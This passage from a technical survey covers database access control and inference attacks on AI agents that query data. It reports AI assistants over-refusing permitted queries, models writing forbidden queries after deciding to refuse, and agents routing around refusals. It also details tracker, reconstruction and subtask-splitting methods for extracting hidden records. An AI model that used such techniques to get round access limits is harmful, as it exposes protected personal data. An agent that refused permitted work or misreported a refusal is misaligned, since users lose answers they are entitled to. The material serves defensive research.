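Both groups meet the minimum size, so the database answers both queries. Only one engineer joined in 2026, so the difference between the two answers, 400 − 310 = 90, is that engineer's salary. Passant could enforce the minimum group size, but it would also allow both queries because it checks each one separately.

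### Trackers

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), call the group of earlier engineers an *individual tracker*, a method they credit to Jan Schlörer. The questioner starts with a description that fits exactly one person and splits it into two parts, *A* and *B*, here "engineer" and "joined in 2026". If *q* is the total for a group, then

*q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A and not B)*.

This requires some knowledge about each target. A *general tracker* works for everyone. If the database has *n* records and the smallest permitted group has *k*, a general tracker is any group *T* with at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* members. The questioner first adds *q(T)* and *q(not T)* to get the total *Q* for the whole database. For any group *C* that is too small to ask about,

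*q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q*.

The two totals on the right count the members of *C* twice and everyone else once, so subtracting *Q* leaves the total for *C*. If the company lowered its minimum to two, the four engineers would be a general tracker. Suppose the ten employees together earn 1,100 and the director earns 180. The total for "director or engineer" is 580 and the total for "director or not an engineer" is 700, so the questioner can calculate the director's salary as 580 + 700 − 1,100 = 180 without knowing whether the director is an engineer.

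With a minimum of three, a general tracker would need at least six members and at most four, so none exists. But Denning and colleagues show that two groups, one containing the other, can replace it. In this company, the smaller group needs three or four members and the larger six or seven. Such a pair can exist as long as *k* is at most a third of *n*. Stricter limits block queries on groups of most sizes, and even then individual trackers often still work.

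Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98% of the records in a medical database, and there are at most 1,024 ways to split that many characteristics into two parts. If all values of a characteristic are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are general trackers, so a guessed group will usually work. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't give exact statistics for arbitrary groups and also keep every record secret.

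*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) traced the problem to access controls that "have no notion of a history of information already given out". A system can give less exact answers, or it can keep that history and refuse some queries.

### How much noise is enough

Dinur and Nissim worked out how inexact the answers have to be to protect the data in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). In their model, a database holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of *n* people. A query can cover any group of these people and returns the number of ones in the group, with an error of at most *E*.

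Suppose first that the questioner can ask about every possible group. They then search for any list of *n* bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. Some people may have a true bit of 1 but a 0 in this list. The true count for this group is its size, and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within *E* of the same answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same argument applies to people whose true bit is 0 but who have a 1 in the list, so the list is wrong for at most 4*E* people. If *E* is at most 1% of *n*, the questioner recovers at least 96% of the bits.

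That attack needs 2ⁿ queries, so it is practical only for tiny databases. Dinur and Nissim's main result is an attack that needs only about *n* log² *n* queries about random groups, followed by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. It recovers nearly all the bits whenever the error grows more slowly than √*n*. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, an error that hardly matters in a count of 400,000 but makes a count of 500 meaningless.

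The alternative is to limit the number of queries. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004), Dwork and Nissim describe the earlier result as a choice between adding so much noise that the database becomes almost useless and limiting queries to a number that grows more slowly than the database. They thought such a limit was becoming realistic as databases grew.

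### Refusals that reveal nothing

An *auditor* gives exact answers but refuses a query if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal something protected. For salary totals, it can write each group as a row of ones and zeros, with one column per employee:

```
Engineers                    1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
Engineers before 2026        1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
Difference                   0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
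```

If salaries can be any number, a set of totals reveals one person's salary exactly when adding or subtracting multiples of those totals can cancel out every salary except that person's. If two totals reveal a salary only when combined, the auditor can answer either one but must then refuse the other.

Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes this online auditing from offline auditing, which looks for breaches after the fact. Online auditing has the added problem that refusals can leak information. Xiong's *Statistical Databases Query Auditing* gives an example in which the questioner learns that three hidden numbers sum to 15 and asks for the largest. If the largest is 7, the answer doesn't show which number is 7 or what the other two are. If it is 5, all three must be 5. An auditor that looks at the numbers and refuses only when the answer would reveal one of them therefore reveals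 all three by refusing. Adding random refusals doesn't stop the leak, and it requires the auditor to remember which queries it refused at random and recognise them when reworded.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed *simulatable auditing* in 2005 to solve this problem. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new query and the earlier queries and answers. The questioner already has all of these and could have predicted every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing. However, the auditor must refuse whenever an answer would expose any data consistent with the earlier answers, even if it would not expose the actual data. For example, if three numbers are known to add up to 15, it refuses to give the largest even when they are 2, 6 and 7. The auditor for salary totals is already simulatable because it looks only at the groups, and Blockaid's decisions reveal nothing for a similar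 reason.

If an auditor keeps a separate query history for each person, two colleagues can each request one total and combine the answers to reveal protected data. A shared history prevents this, but then one person's query can lead the auditor to refuse a query that another person needs for their work.

### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy combines noise with a running total. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, explains that it addresses a problem that remains even when a system fully controls access to data, its flow and its purpose. The guarantee compares two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record. A randomised program *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

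*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*.

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The program can achieve this for a total by adding random noise whose typical size is the largest amount one person can contribute, divided by ε.

The values of ε add up over several queries, even if each query depends on earlier answers. An administrator can therefore set a total, the *privacy budget*, and deduct each query's ε until nothing is left. The guarantee holds regardless of what the questioner already knows or how they combine the answers.

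Suppose no salary exceeds 200, and the two totals for engineers each use half of a budget of 1. The typical noise is then 200 / 0.5 = 400, as much as all four engineers earn together. The same noise would be well under 1% of the total for 10,000 employees. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about large groups. It can't help Ben's assistant find the title of a meeting, because that answer depends on a single row, and the noise is meant to hide the effect of any single row.

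### Users who can also write

An assistant that manages a calendar has to change it as well as read it. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2016) points out that earlier work on database access control mostly assumed an attacker who only runs SELECT queries. Real users can also insert and delete rows, grant permissions, and create views and *triggers*, which are procedures the database runs automatically when a table changes. Security guarantees proved for users who can only read data can fail when users have these other commands.

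Suppose Ben's assistant may add rows to Attendances so that it can sign him up for events. It adds (2, 6), which makes Ben an attendee of the party. The views V₃ and V₄ determine what he may see based on the events he attends, so they now include the party's title and Chi's attendance. The policy permits both the insertion and the later queries, but together they reveal what it was meant to hide. Guarnieri and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user may insert values into one table and read a view of the values that table shares with a hidden one. The user can learn whether the hidden table contains a value by inserting it and checking the view.

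Information can also leak through a *key constraint*, which prevents two rows from having the same identifier. In Attendances, the identifier is the pair of user and event. Suppose the assistant may sign up anyone for any event but may not see who attends the party. If it tries to sign up Chi, the database reports a duplicate if she already attends and accepts the row otherwise, so either result reveals whether she was already going. A row filter on SELECT doesn't prevent this, because the database has to check the constraint against all rows, including hidden ones. Some systems with several security levels store a second version of the row instead of reporting a duplicate, but the SQL standard doesn't support this.

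Guarnieri and colleagues tried five attacks by hand on the versions of six database systems available at the time. Two attacks aimed to learn hidden data, one through a key constraint and the other through a trigger whose effect depended on a hidden table. None of the six systems prevented either. The other three aimed to make unauthorised changes:

| System | Trigger that runs with another user's privileges | Passing on read access through a view | Regaining a withdrawn permission |
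|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | feature missing | prevented | prevented |
| IBM DB2 | feature missing | prevented | succeeded |
| MySQL | feature missing | prevented | succeeded |
| Firebird | succeeded | prevented | succeeded |
| SQL Server | succeeded | feature missing | feature missing |
| PostgreSQL | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |

Their own mechanism checks every command before it runs, including commands that come from triggers. One part checks that the policy authorises each change. The other works out what the user could learn from the command and allows it only if the user could already infer this from data they may read. For an insertion, this second part considers which views might change and what the user would learn about each constraint if the insertion succeeded or caused an error. The mechanism would refuse to let the assistant sign up Chi for the party, whether or not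 she is already going. The refusal reveals nothing, because it depends only on data that Ben may read.

Guarnieri and colleagues proved that this mechanism prevents both unauthorised changes and leaks in their model, which assumes that users don't work together. But it rejects some harmless commands, and they point out that no algorithm can avoid this for the full relational calculus. Even a user with permission to insert a row may not be able to insert it if they can't see whether it already exists. The prototype stopped all five attacks. In tests of two example commands on up to 100,000 rows, each check took less than a second.

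### FactGate's allowance for a whole task

Row filters, authorization views and Guarnieri's mechanism all limit what a user may learn, but not how much of the permitted data an agent may collect for one task. Wu designed FactGate to limit that amount. A person approves a task with a fixed allowance, which the agent and all its subtasks share. A ledger records which facts the task has already used, so requesting the same fact again does not reduce the allowance.

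The allowance consists of three budgets. The *result* budget limits how many distinct values FactGate releases. The *dependency* budget limits how many distinct stored facts the answers draw on, so an average over a million rows uses a lot of this budget even though it returns only one number. The *outcome* budget counts the distinct conditions an agent tests and the distinct combinations of query and result, because even an empty answer can be informative.

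Wu illustrates the charges with a five-row table of IDs, departments and amounts, in which three rows belong to department S. The queries run in this order:

| Query | Result | Dependency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID and amount for department S | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| The same IDs alone, then the amounts alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One page of the original answer, with two rows | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The original query, with "amount over 5" added | 0 | 0 | 2 |
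| Exact repetition of the original query, even by a subtask | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original query releases two values from each of three rows. It draws on four facts about each row: its existence, department, ID and amount. FactGate runs each query but withholds the answer until it has computed the new charges. If any budget would overflow, it refuses the query and charges nothing to the three budgets. A separate request budget limits the number of attempts, including refused ones.

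FactGate works on a fixed copy of the database, so the data can't change during a task. An entry in the ledger therefore always matches the data the agent is using, whereas an old row in Blockaid's trace may not. However, the copy itself may be out of date.

To test the budgets, Wu used a sequence of 100 queries, some of which depended on earlier answers. PostgreSQL's row-level security allowed all of them. Wu set each of FactGate's budgets to 70% of the distinct facts that the whole sequence would use. FactGate answered 36 queries, refused the next one and released nothing more. Simple limits on the number of rows or queries, also set at 70%, let the agent draw on all 18 stored facts whatever the order of the queries, while FactGate kept it to 12. Wu also ran an ordinary agent on a task with a legitimate goal, which it reached after one refusal in all 36 runs.

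New queries took 22 to 144 times as long as they did without FactGate. The highest ratio came from a small query that slowed from 0.9 to 130 milliseconds, a delay that would hardly affect an agent. A three-row summary that drew on 1.2 million facts took about 2.5 seconds, up from 0.03. The limited query language is a greater obstacle. FactGate accepted none of the 22 query templates in the TPC-H benchmark, mostly because they use subqueries or unsupported arithmetic.

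FactGate limits how many facts it releases, but not what an agent can infer from them. In the salary example, suppose the agent has already asked for the engineers' total salary. If it then asks for the total for those who joined before 2026, the three salaries this query draws on are already in the ledger, so only the joining dates count against the dependency budget. The second query therefore uses less of the budget than the first, even though it reveals the newcomer's salary.

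An agent can also find a hidden number by asking yes/no questions, such as how many employees named Chi earn more than 100, and halving the range of possible values each time. Each question uses two outcomes, one for the new condition and one for the new combination of query and result. Wu calculates that the default outcome budget of 128 is enough to recover any 64-bit number exactly.

### Questions from an agent

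An agent can easily carry out attacks that would exhaust a person. It can try 1,024 ways to split a description with a short Python loop. Dinur and Nissim's attack on a database of 10,000 people needs on the order of a million queries, which would take less than an hour if the database answered each in a millisecond. A minimum group size gave some protection in practice when people had to find trackers by hand, but most of that protection is lost when an agent can do the search.

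An agent can reveal protected data this way without a malicious user or goal. If Ben asks what the newest engineer earns and the database rejects the query, his assistant may look for another way to get the number, as it would after any other error. One obvious way is to subtract one permitted total from another.

When a system applies a limit to each subtask separately, an agent can get around the limit by creating more subtasks. In FactGate, subtasks share the three budgets, but each has its own request budget. From each refusal, the agent learns whether the new facts would have fitted within the remaining allowance. With the default settings, one task can receive up to 128 refusals, and ten tasks in the same family can receive up to 1,280. A person has to approve every subtask, which keeps the number down but also limits how independently the agent can work.

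The ledger also ends with the task, but an agent's notes may remain. Two separately approved tasks have separate allowances, and an agent with access to both sets of answers can combine them. FactGate relies on the people who approve tasks to notice this, which requires them to know what earlier tasks released and what the agent kept.

The guarantees of differential privacy and simulatable auditing don't depend on the questioner's skill or effort, so they hold against more capable agents as long as the system counts all the questions together. FactGate's limit on released facts also holds, but a more capable agent can infer more from the same number of facts. Wu therefore recommends choosing an allowance that would be acceptable even if the agent used all of it.

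## A company assistant with SQL access, and models that judge access

Many companies keep their permission rules in application code rather than in the database, so an assistant that queries the database directly bypasses them. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes a case at Evil Martians, a software consultancy. The firm uses an internal application, Solaris, for staffing, time off, revenue and payments. Its built-in assistant, Ocean, answers employees' questions by writing SQL. Ocean could run only single SELECT statements, so it couldn't change any data. That seemed sufficient, because most of the data was open to the whole company. Then the firm moved its peer reviews into Solaris, and the CEO asked whether Ocean could reveal them.

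Nobody was sure, so the developers tried it on demonstration data. They asked Ocean for all active peer review assignments, including written feedback and scores. Ocean returned everything, plus a column of reviewer names they hadn't requested. The request contained no trick, and any employee could have typed it.

Solaris's permission rules worked, but only the application's normal pages applied them. Ocean ran its queries with the application's database privileges instead of the employee's. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy* because it uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Most accounts of confused deputies in AI systems assume an attacker, but here an ordinary question was enough to cause the problem. Ocean could also read settings, audit records and its own past chats.

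### The options the developers rejected

Removing SQL would have closed the leak, but employees used Ocean to answer questions nobody had planned for, such as which projects two people had worked on at the same time. These questions require joins, filters and grouping across several tables.

If the developers had written one tool for each kind of question, every new kind would have needed another parameter or another tool. The set of tools and parameters would have grown with the database, and some useful questions would still not have been covered.

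Database views or roles would have duplicated rules that already existed in Ruby, the language Solaris is written in. Solaris also runs on SQLite, which has no user roles or row-level security. The developers would have needed their own query rewriter to do what INGRES did, and they didn't want the privacy of the reviews to depend on one.

They built a prototype that generated a lookup tool from each permission rule. It worked, but they deleted most of it because it added a tool to the menu for every rule and its code was harder to audit than the rules it was meant to protect.

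### How many tools a model can handle

Models choose tools less accurately from long menus. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a menu of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a menu of 640. The descriptions of 752 of Alibaba Cloud's own tools did not fit into the model's context window. When a search program selected 15 tools for each request from a catalogue of 3,616, the model chose correctly 81.6% of the time.

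But the search can miss the right tool. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), a search that always returned five tools from a catalogue of 3,251 included the right one for only 64.7% of requests. Longer lists include the right tool more often but make the choice harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when the length of the list varied with the request and was usually shorter.

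For a small set of recurring questions, fixed tools can work better than SQL. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) compared the two on the database of a fictional film rental shop, using four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models scored 0.94 out of 1 with five tools designed for the shop's typical tasks, and 0.67 with SQL. One reason was that the tools contained the shop's business rules. For example, a rental is overdue only after its rental period has ended, but models writing SQL often just checked whether the customer had returned the film. Simpler tools that mostly looked up single tables scored 0.61, slightly worse than SQL, because the models had to combine the results of separate lookups themselves.

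Bogliolo designed the five tools for the same 17 tasks used in the test, and larger models would probably write better SQL. The tools also can't answer a question outside their scope until someone writes and reviews a new tool, a limit Ocean's users would run into often.

### Two paths to the data

Evil Martians left the permission rules in Ruby and made Ocean's tools check them. For each table, a policy now lists the rows that the current user may see through Ocean, the columns Ocean may show, and notes for the model. For peer reviews, the rows are the active assignments in which the user is the reviewer. The columns include dates and the ID numbers of the people involved, but no feedback or scores. Ocean can't read a table without such a declaration, so new tables stay hidden until a developer adds one.

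Ocean can then reach the data in two ways:

- `database_query` runs free SQL, but only over tables whose rows and columns are all open to everyone. A parser lists the tables that a query mentions. If any of them is restricted, the tool rejects the query and tells the model to use the other tool.
- `authorized_model_query` reads one table at a time. The model chooses the table, the columns, exact values to filter by, a sort order and a limit. The application applies the user's row restriction and returns only permitted columns.

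The check on free SQL only needs table names, so it avoids the undecidable questions that arise with authorization views. It depends on a parser that the developers took from PostgreSQL, although Solaris runs on SQLite. If the parser and SQLite interpreted a query as reading different tables, the check could miss a restricted one. The developers therefore limit Ocean to a subset of SQL that they tested with both.

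The other tool filters rows, as INGRES did, but it accepts only requests simple enough for the application to build the whole query, so no one has to write a rewriter for arbitrary SQL.

Platonov and Turner trace a question that needs both tools. An employee wants the name and grade of everyone they still have to review. They also want to know on which demonstration projects they worked at the same time as that person, and which business area the earliest person on each project belongs to. Ocean proceeds as follows:

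1. It looks up the peer review table and learns which tool to use and which columns it can see.
2. It calls `authorized_model_query`, which returns one pending review of employee 167 by employee 49.
3. It looks up employee 167 with a search tool and gets a name and a grade.
4. It uses free SQL on the project tables and finds one shared project, with the dates for both people.
5. It runs two more SQL queries to find the earliest person on the project and their business area.

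This takes six calls, whereas one SQL query might have been enough before. But the feedback and scores never appear in a tool's output, so the model can't repeat them.

The assistant loses more expressiveness when more of the data is restricted, because queries on restricted data go through `authorized_model_query`, which can't join tables, group rows or filter by a range of dates. If an employee wants to know how many reviews they completed each month, Ocean has to fetch the rows and count them itself, which is easy for one person's reviews but not for a table with 100,000 restricted rows. The design suits Solaris because most of its data is open. In Ben's calendar, only the Users table is open, so almost every question would have to go through the narrower tool. His assistant could still use two steps to find the colleagues who share no event with him, as it would under Blockaid.

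### When the assistant refuses too much

When the developers repeated their original test, Ocean returned two assignments without the feedback or scores and said what it couldn't show. But it had also become too cautious. When someone asked, "Show me all reviews in the company happening now", it answered that it had no tool to see reviews across the company, although the policy allowed it to show some information about those reviews.

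The developers fixed this by stating in the prompt that "all" means all rows the user may see. Ocean then ran the query and returned the permitted information. The tools enforce the access rules, so a badly worded prompt can't reveal a score, though it can keep an employee from getting an answer.

They also moved advice about particular tables from the prompt into the policies, so Ocean's tools can return it when needed. For example, one note explains that only the current user's review assignments are visible. Ordinary row filters don't provide this warning.

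One of the two ways Evil Martians test Ocean is a set of fourteen tests with real model calls, which cover failures the developers already know about. One test stores a made-up secret in the settings table, prompts Ocean to print every setting, and searches the answer for the secret. The test also fails if Ocean tries to read the table with free SQL, even if the tool rejects the query. These two checks distinguish a model choosing the wrong tool from a tool letting data through.

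A second set of 50 cases covers different user roles, topics and longer conversations. A program checks the answers for required facts and leaked secrets, and a separate model grades their quality. If an answer contains a secret, the case fails before the grading starts. Platonov and Turner don't report how often Ocean passes the cases in either set.

### Asking a model to follow the rules

Platonov and Turner argue that a privacy rule in a prompt is only a "suggestion". Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, measured how well models follow such rules. They started from three benchmarks in which a model turns questions into SQL: Spider; BIRD, which has more realistic databases; and LiveSQLBench, which imitates company workloads and includes commands that change data. They used a language model to invent plausible job roles for each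 database, with permissions for individual columns, and had four experts review them.

Each of the 13 models received a question, a description of the database and the permissions of one role. The model had to either write a suitable query or refuse. The table gives violations first and wrongful refusals second, both as percentages of all requests.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
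| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6 / 0.6 | 49.9 / 0.1 | 45.2 / 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7 / 0.1 | 65.1 / 0.1 | 82.0 / 0.3 |

The strongest models did much better than the small ones, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek did much better than the coding version. Skill at SQL alone didn't help. Snowflake's model, trained specifically to write SQL, almost never refused. It often concluded in its reasoning that it should refuse, then wrote a query anyway.

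Even the strongest models made more errors on harder databases, and violations rose with the number of tables needed to answer a question. About a quarter of the requests in LiveSQLBench were permitted, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8.6% means it wrongly refused more than a third of those.

These rates don't translate directly into leaks at a company. Between 47% and 76% of the requests in the benchmarks were forbidden, probably a far larger share than among ordinary employees' requests. Newer models probably also make fewer errors. "Violation" is also broader than "leak". It includes cases where the model should have refused a question but instead wrote a query that uses only permitted columns. About two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD were of this kind. A database would run such a query, and the user would get an answer to a different question from the one they asked.

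Fei and colleagues also tried hiding the forbidden columns from the model. This reduced violations for several weaker models, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It more often answered with whatever columns it could see, and it correctly guessed the names of hidden columns about twice as often as it had used forbidden columns when they were visible.

Training on examples of permitted and forbidden requests mostly replaced one error with the other. For Qwen2.5-14B on Spider, it reduced violations from 36.9% to 4.3% but increased wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 19.9%. Fei and colleagues conclude that a deterministic program still has to enforce access, however well the model behaves.

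### Asking a second model to check

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. One writes the query without seeing the permissions. The other receives the query and the permissions, lists the tables and columns involved, and decides whether the query may run. The paper compares this with a single model that does both, using versions of Spider and BIRD with four roles per database.

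They scored the decisions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or wrongly flags others. When GPT-4o-mini checked its own queries, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. But when LLaMA 3.1 or Mistral-7B checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, F1 was about 0.67, lower than with no checker.

Long policies caused the most errors. When GPT-4o-mini checked requests, it let through 5.5% of forbidden ones with a policy of about 2,700 characters, 17.3% at 8,000 characters and 33.0% at 22,700. On the longest policies, a single GPT-4o-mini with a few worked examples in its prompt let through only 19.2%. Summers found a similar pattern when language models checked queries against a growing number of data-flow policies. A program that compares column names with a list does not become less accurate as the list grows.

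Mistral-7B sometimes began its answer with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query, an error that had little to do with understanding the policy. An application that checked only for the refusal would have counted the answer as a success.

### Preventing the model from writing forbidden columns

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible token, and the software picks the next one based on these scores. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) uses these scores to enforce permissions. The paper's program, PCC-SQL, tracks which part of the query the model is writing. Wherever a column name comes next, PCC-SQL sets the scores of all forbidden names to minus infinity, so the model can only continue with a permitted one. If there is none,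 the program refuses the request.

Permissions depend on how a query uses a column. A public column may appear anywhere in a query, a hidden column may not appear at all, and others may appear only in conditions or only inside a count, sum or average. If the policy allows only aggregates of salaries, the assistant cannot write `SELECT salary` but can write `SELECT AVG(salary)`. A list of forbidden columns would have to allow both queries or prohibit both.

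Miyamoto and colleagues compared PCC-SQL with other methods on 1,034 Spider questions. The simplest alternative is to instruct the model in the prompt. In the two-model method, the same model writes and checks the query. In the retry method, a program checks each query and reports any misused columns to the model, which can try again up to three times.

| Method | Model | Leaks, all questions | Permitted questions with a compliant query | Permitted questions with the correct answer |
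|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 30.7% | 74.3% | 58.8% |
| Two models | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 13.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| PCC-SQL | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0% | 89.0% | 47.2% |
| Prompt only | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 4.8% | 38.3% | 33.8% |
| PCC-SQL | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0% | 83.3% | 48.2% |
| Prompt only | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 70.9% | 56.1% |
| Retry | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 78.5% | 62.0% |
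| Prompt only | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.4% | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| Retry | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 94.2% | 76.9% |

With only a prompt, the larger Qwen model leaked little but refused more than half of the permitted questions. Adding a second model reduced the smaller Qwen model's leaks by more than half but left many more permitted questions unanswered. PCC-SQL eliminated leaks for every model Miyamoto and colleagues tried it with. However, the smaller Qwen model gave fewer correct answers with it, because the model often completed a query that was permitted but wrong.

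The success rate for forbidden questions has a similar problem. PCC-SQL with the smaller Qwen model returned a permitted query for 88% of them, which Miyamoto and colleagues count as a success. They checked only that the query complied with the policy and ran without an error, not that it came close to what the user wanted. If someone asks for a list of salaries, the average salary would be useful and a list of departments wouldn't, but both could count as successes.

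The guarantee of zero leaks applies only to how a single query uses columns. If names are public and salaries may appear in averages, the model can still write

```
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM Employee WHERE name = 'Chi'
```

and the result is Chi's salary if only one employee has that name. PCC-SQL also excludes some parts of SQL, including UNION and CASE, although the supported part covers about 92% of the reference queries for Spider and BIRD. And it needs access to the token scores, so Miyamoto and colleagues couldn't use it with the Claude models.

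An application can get the same guarantee without the scores. In the retry method, the remaining leaks come from queries that still break the policy after the last attempt. The program has already detected these violations, so it could block the queries. Leaks would then fall to zero by this measure, and no compliant answers would be lost. Ocean's `database_query` does much the same when it rejects a query and returns the name of the tool the model should use instead.

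In this arrangement, a stronger model mainly helps by answering more questions. With only a prompt, Opus 4.5 leaked almost as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5, and slightly more often on BIRD (17.8% against 16.0%). When the models received feedback from a program on what was wrong with their queries, Opus answered 77% of the permitted Spider questions correctly, compared with 62% for Haiku.

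## Agents that act by writing programs in a restricted language

Ocean needed six tool calls to answer one question, partly because each result had to pass through the model before the next call. An agent that writes a program can leave the intermediate steps to the computer. Suppose Ben's assistant has to remind everyone who attends the budget meeting. With single tool calls, the model looks up the attendees, reads the list and then writes a separate email call for each person. As a program, the job takes two lines, however many people attend:

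```
for person in attendees(5):
    send_email(person, "The budget meeting starts at 3 pm")
```

A program can also pass one tool's output directly to another, or filter a large result before the model sees it. But a general programming language can express far more than reminders, and no checker can determine exactly what an arbitrary program will do. Some designers therefore let agents write programs in a language that rules out certain kinds of harm before the program runs.

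### What agents gain from code

CodeAct (Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early system of this kind. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20% and needed 30% fewer turns than agents that called tools in JSON, a rigid text format. Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Code was at least as accurate as JSON for 11 of them. The other three were older OpenAI models that wrote line breaks as the characters `\n`, which made longer scripts crash.

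Code helped most with long chains of calls, where it led by 18.8 percentage points for chains of 12 or more. When a task needed more than about 70 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave some out in JSON, but in code it still made all 100 calls of the largest task. The tools were stand-ins that only returned their own arguments, so the models had to work out the intermediate results of a chain themselves. The scores measure how well models write calls, which is only part of finishing a task.

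Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested complete tasks on 42 simulated tools for services such as billing, chat and calendars. With ordinary tool calls, every tool's description goes into the prompt on every turn, and every result passes through the model. With code, the model searches for the tools it needs, writes a script and reads only the final output.

| Model | Success, tool calls | Success, code | Tokens per task, tool calls | Tokens per task, code |
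|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Gemma's gain in success could be due to chance. The other gains depended partly on Rai's descriptions of what each tool returns. Without these descriptions, success with code fell to 66.4% for Gemma and 16.0% for Nemotron, well below their results with tool calls. A model that calls one tool at a time can look at a result before deciding what to do with it, but a model that writes a script has to decide how to process the result before seeing it.

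Larger models benefit too. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports 14% higher success and 65% fewer tokens for robots that GPT-6 Astra controlled through code. In one episode, where the robot had to pick up a bowl and put it elsewhere, the code version used 6 model calls and 156,000 tokens. The tool-call version, which received three camera images after every movement, used 17 calls and 816,000 tokens.

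### Object capabilities

An *object capability* is a program value that code must hold to perform an effect. To write to a file, for example, a program needs a value that stands for that file. It can't make this value from the file's name and has to receive it from code that already has access. A designer can therefore limit what a piece of code can do by choosing which values to give it. The idea dates from the 1960s.

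*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses object capabilities to confine agents. The agent writes its actions in the programming language Scala 3, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. TACIT can enforce a policy that lets Ben read a file but keeps its contents from the model behind his assistant. Such a policy is useful when the model runs on another company's servers, or when it may be acting on a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads.

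TACIT puts the contents of such a file in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's program can hold the wrapper but can't open it. The program can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` operation, which applies the function to the hidden text and puts the result in a new wrapper.

That function can read the text, so it must not be able to leak it by printing it, writing it to an ordinary file or sending it to a website. TACIT therefore accepts only *pure* functions, which compute a result and do nothing else.

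### How types track object capabilities

A *type* describes what kind of value an expression has, such as a number or a text. Scala's types can also record which object capabilities a function may use:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | takes a text, returns a whole number, holds no object capability |
| `String ->{f} Int` | the same, but may use the object capability `f` |
| `String => Int` | the same, but may use any object capability |

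The compiler works out the set in braces from the function's text. The set includes `f` if the function writes to `f` or calls a helper that does. The set may be too large, since it also includes object capabilities on branches that never run, but it never leaves out one that the function could use.

The following program, adapted from examples by Odersky and colleagues, reads a secret key for a GitHub account and removes any spaces around it:

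```
requestFileSystem("/secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
  val tidy = key.map { k => k.trim }
  println(tidy)
}
```

The compiler accepts it because the function `k => k.trim` uses no object capability and so has the pure type `String -> String`, which `map` requires. TACIT prints wrappers in two versions, so when the last line prints one, the agent sees `Classified(****)` and Ben sees the key on his own screen.

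Now suppose the agent replaces the third line with

```
  key.map { k => println(s"GitHub API Key: $k") }
```

Printing requires an object capability, here called `out`, so the new function has the type `String ->{out} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. The `map` operation accepts only functions whose set of capabilities is empty, so the compiler rejects the program and the key never leaves the file.

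Types also limit how long an object capability lasts. The one for the folder `/secrets` is valid only inside the block in braces after `requestFileSystem`. If an agent tries to return a function that would read another file after the block ends, the compiler rejects the program, because the function's type would include the folder's object capability and the block's result type may not.

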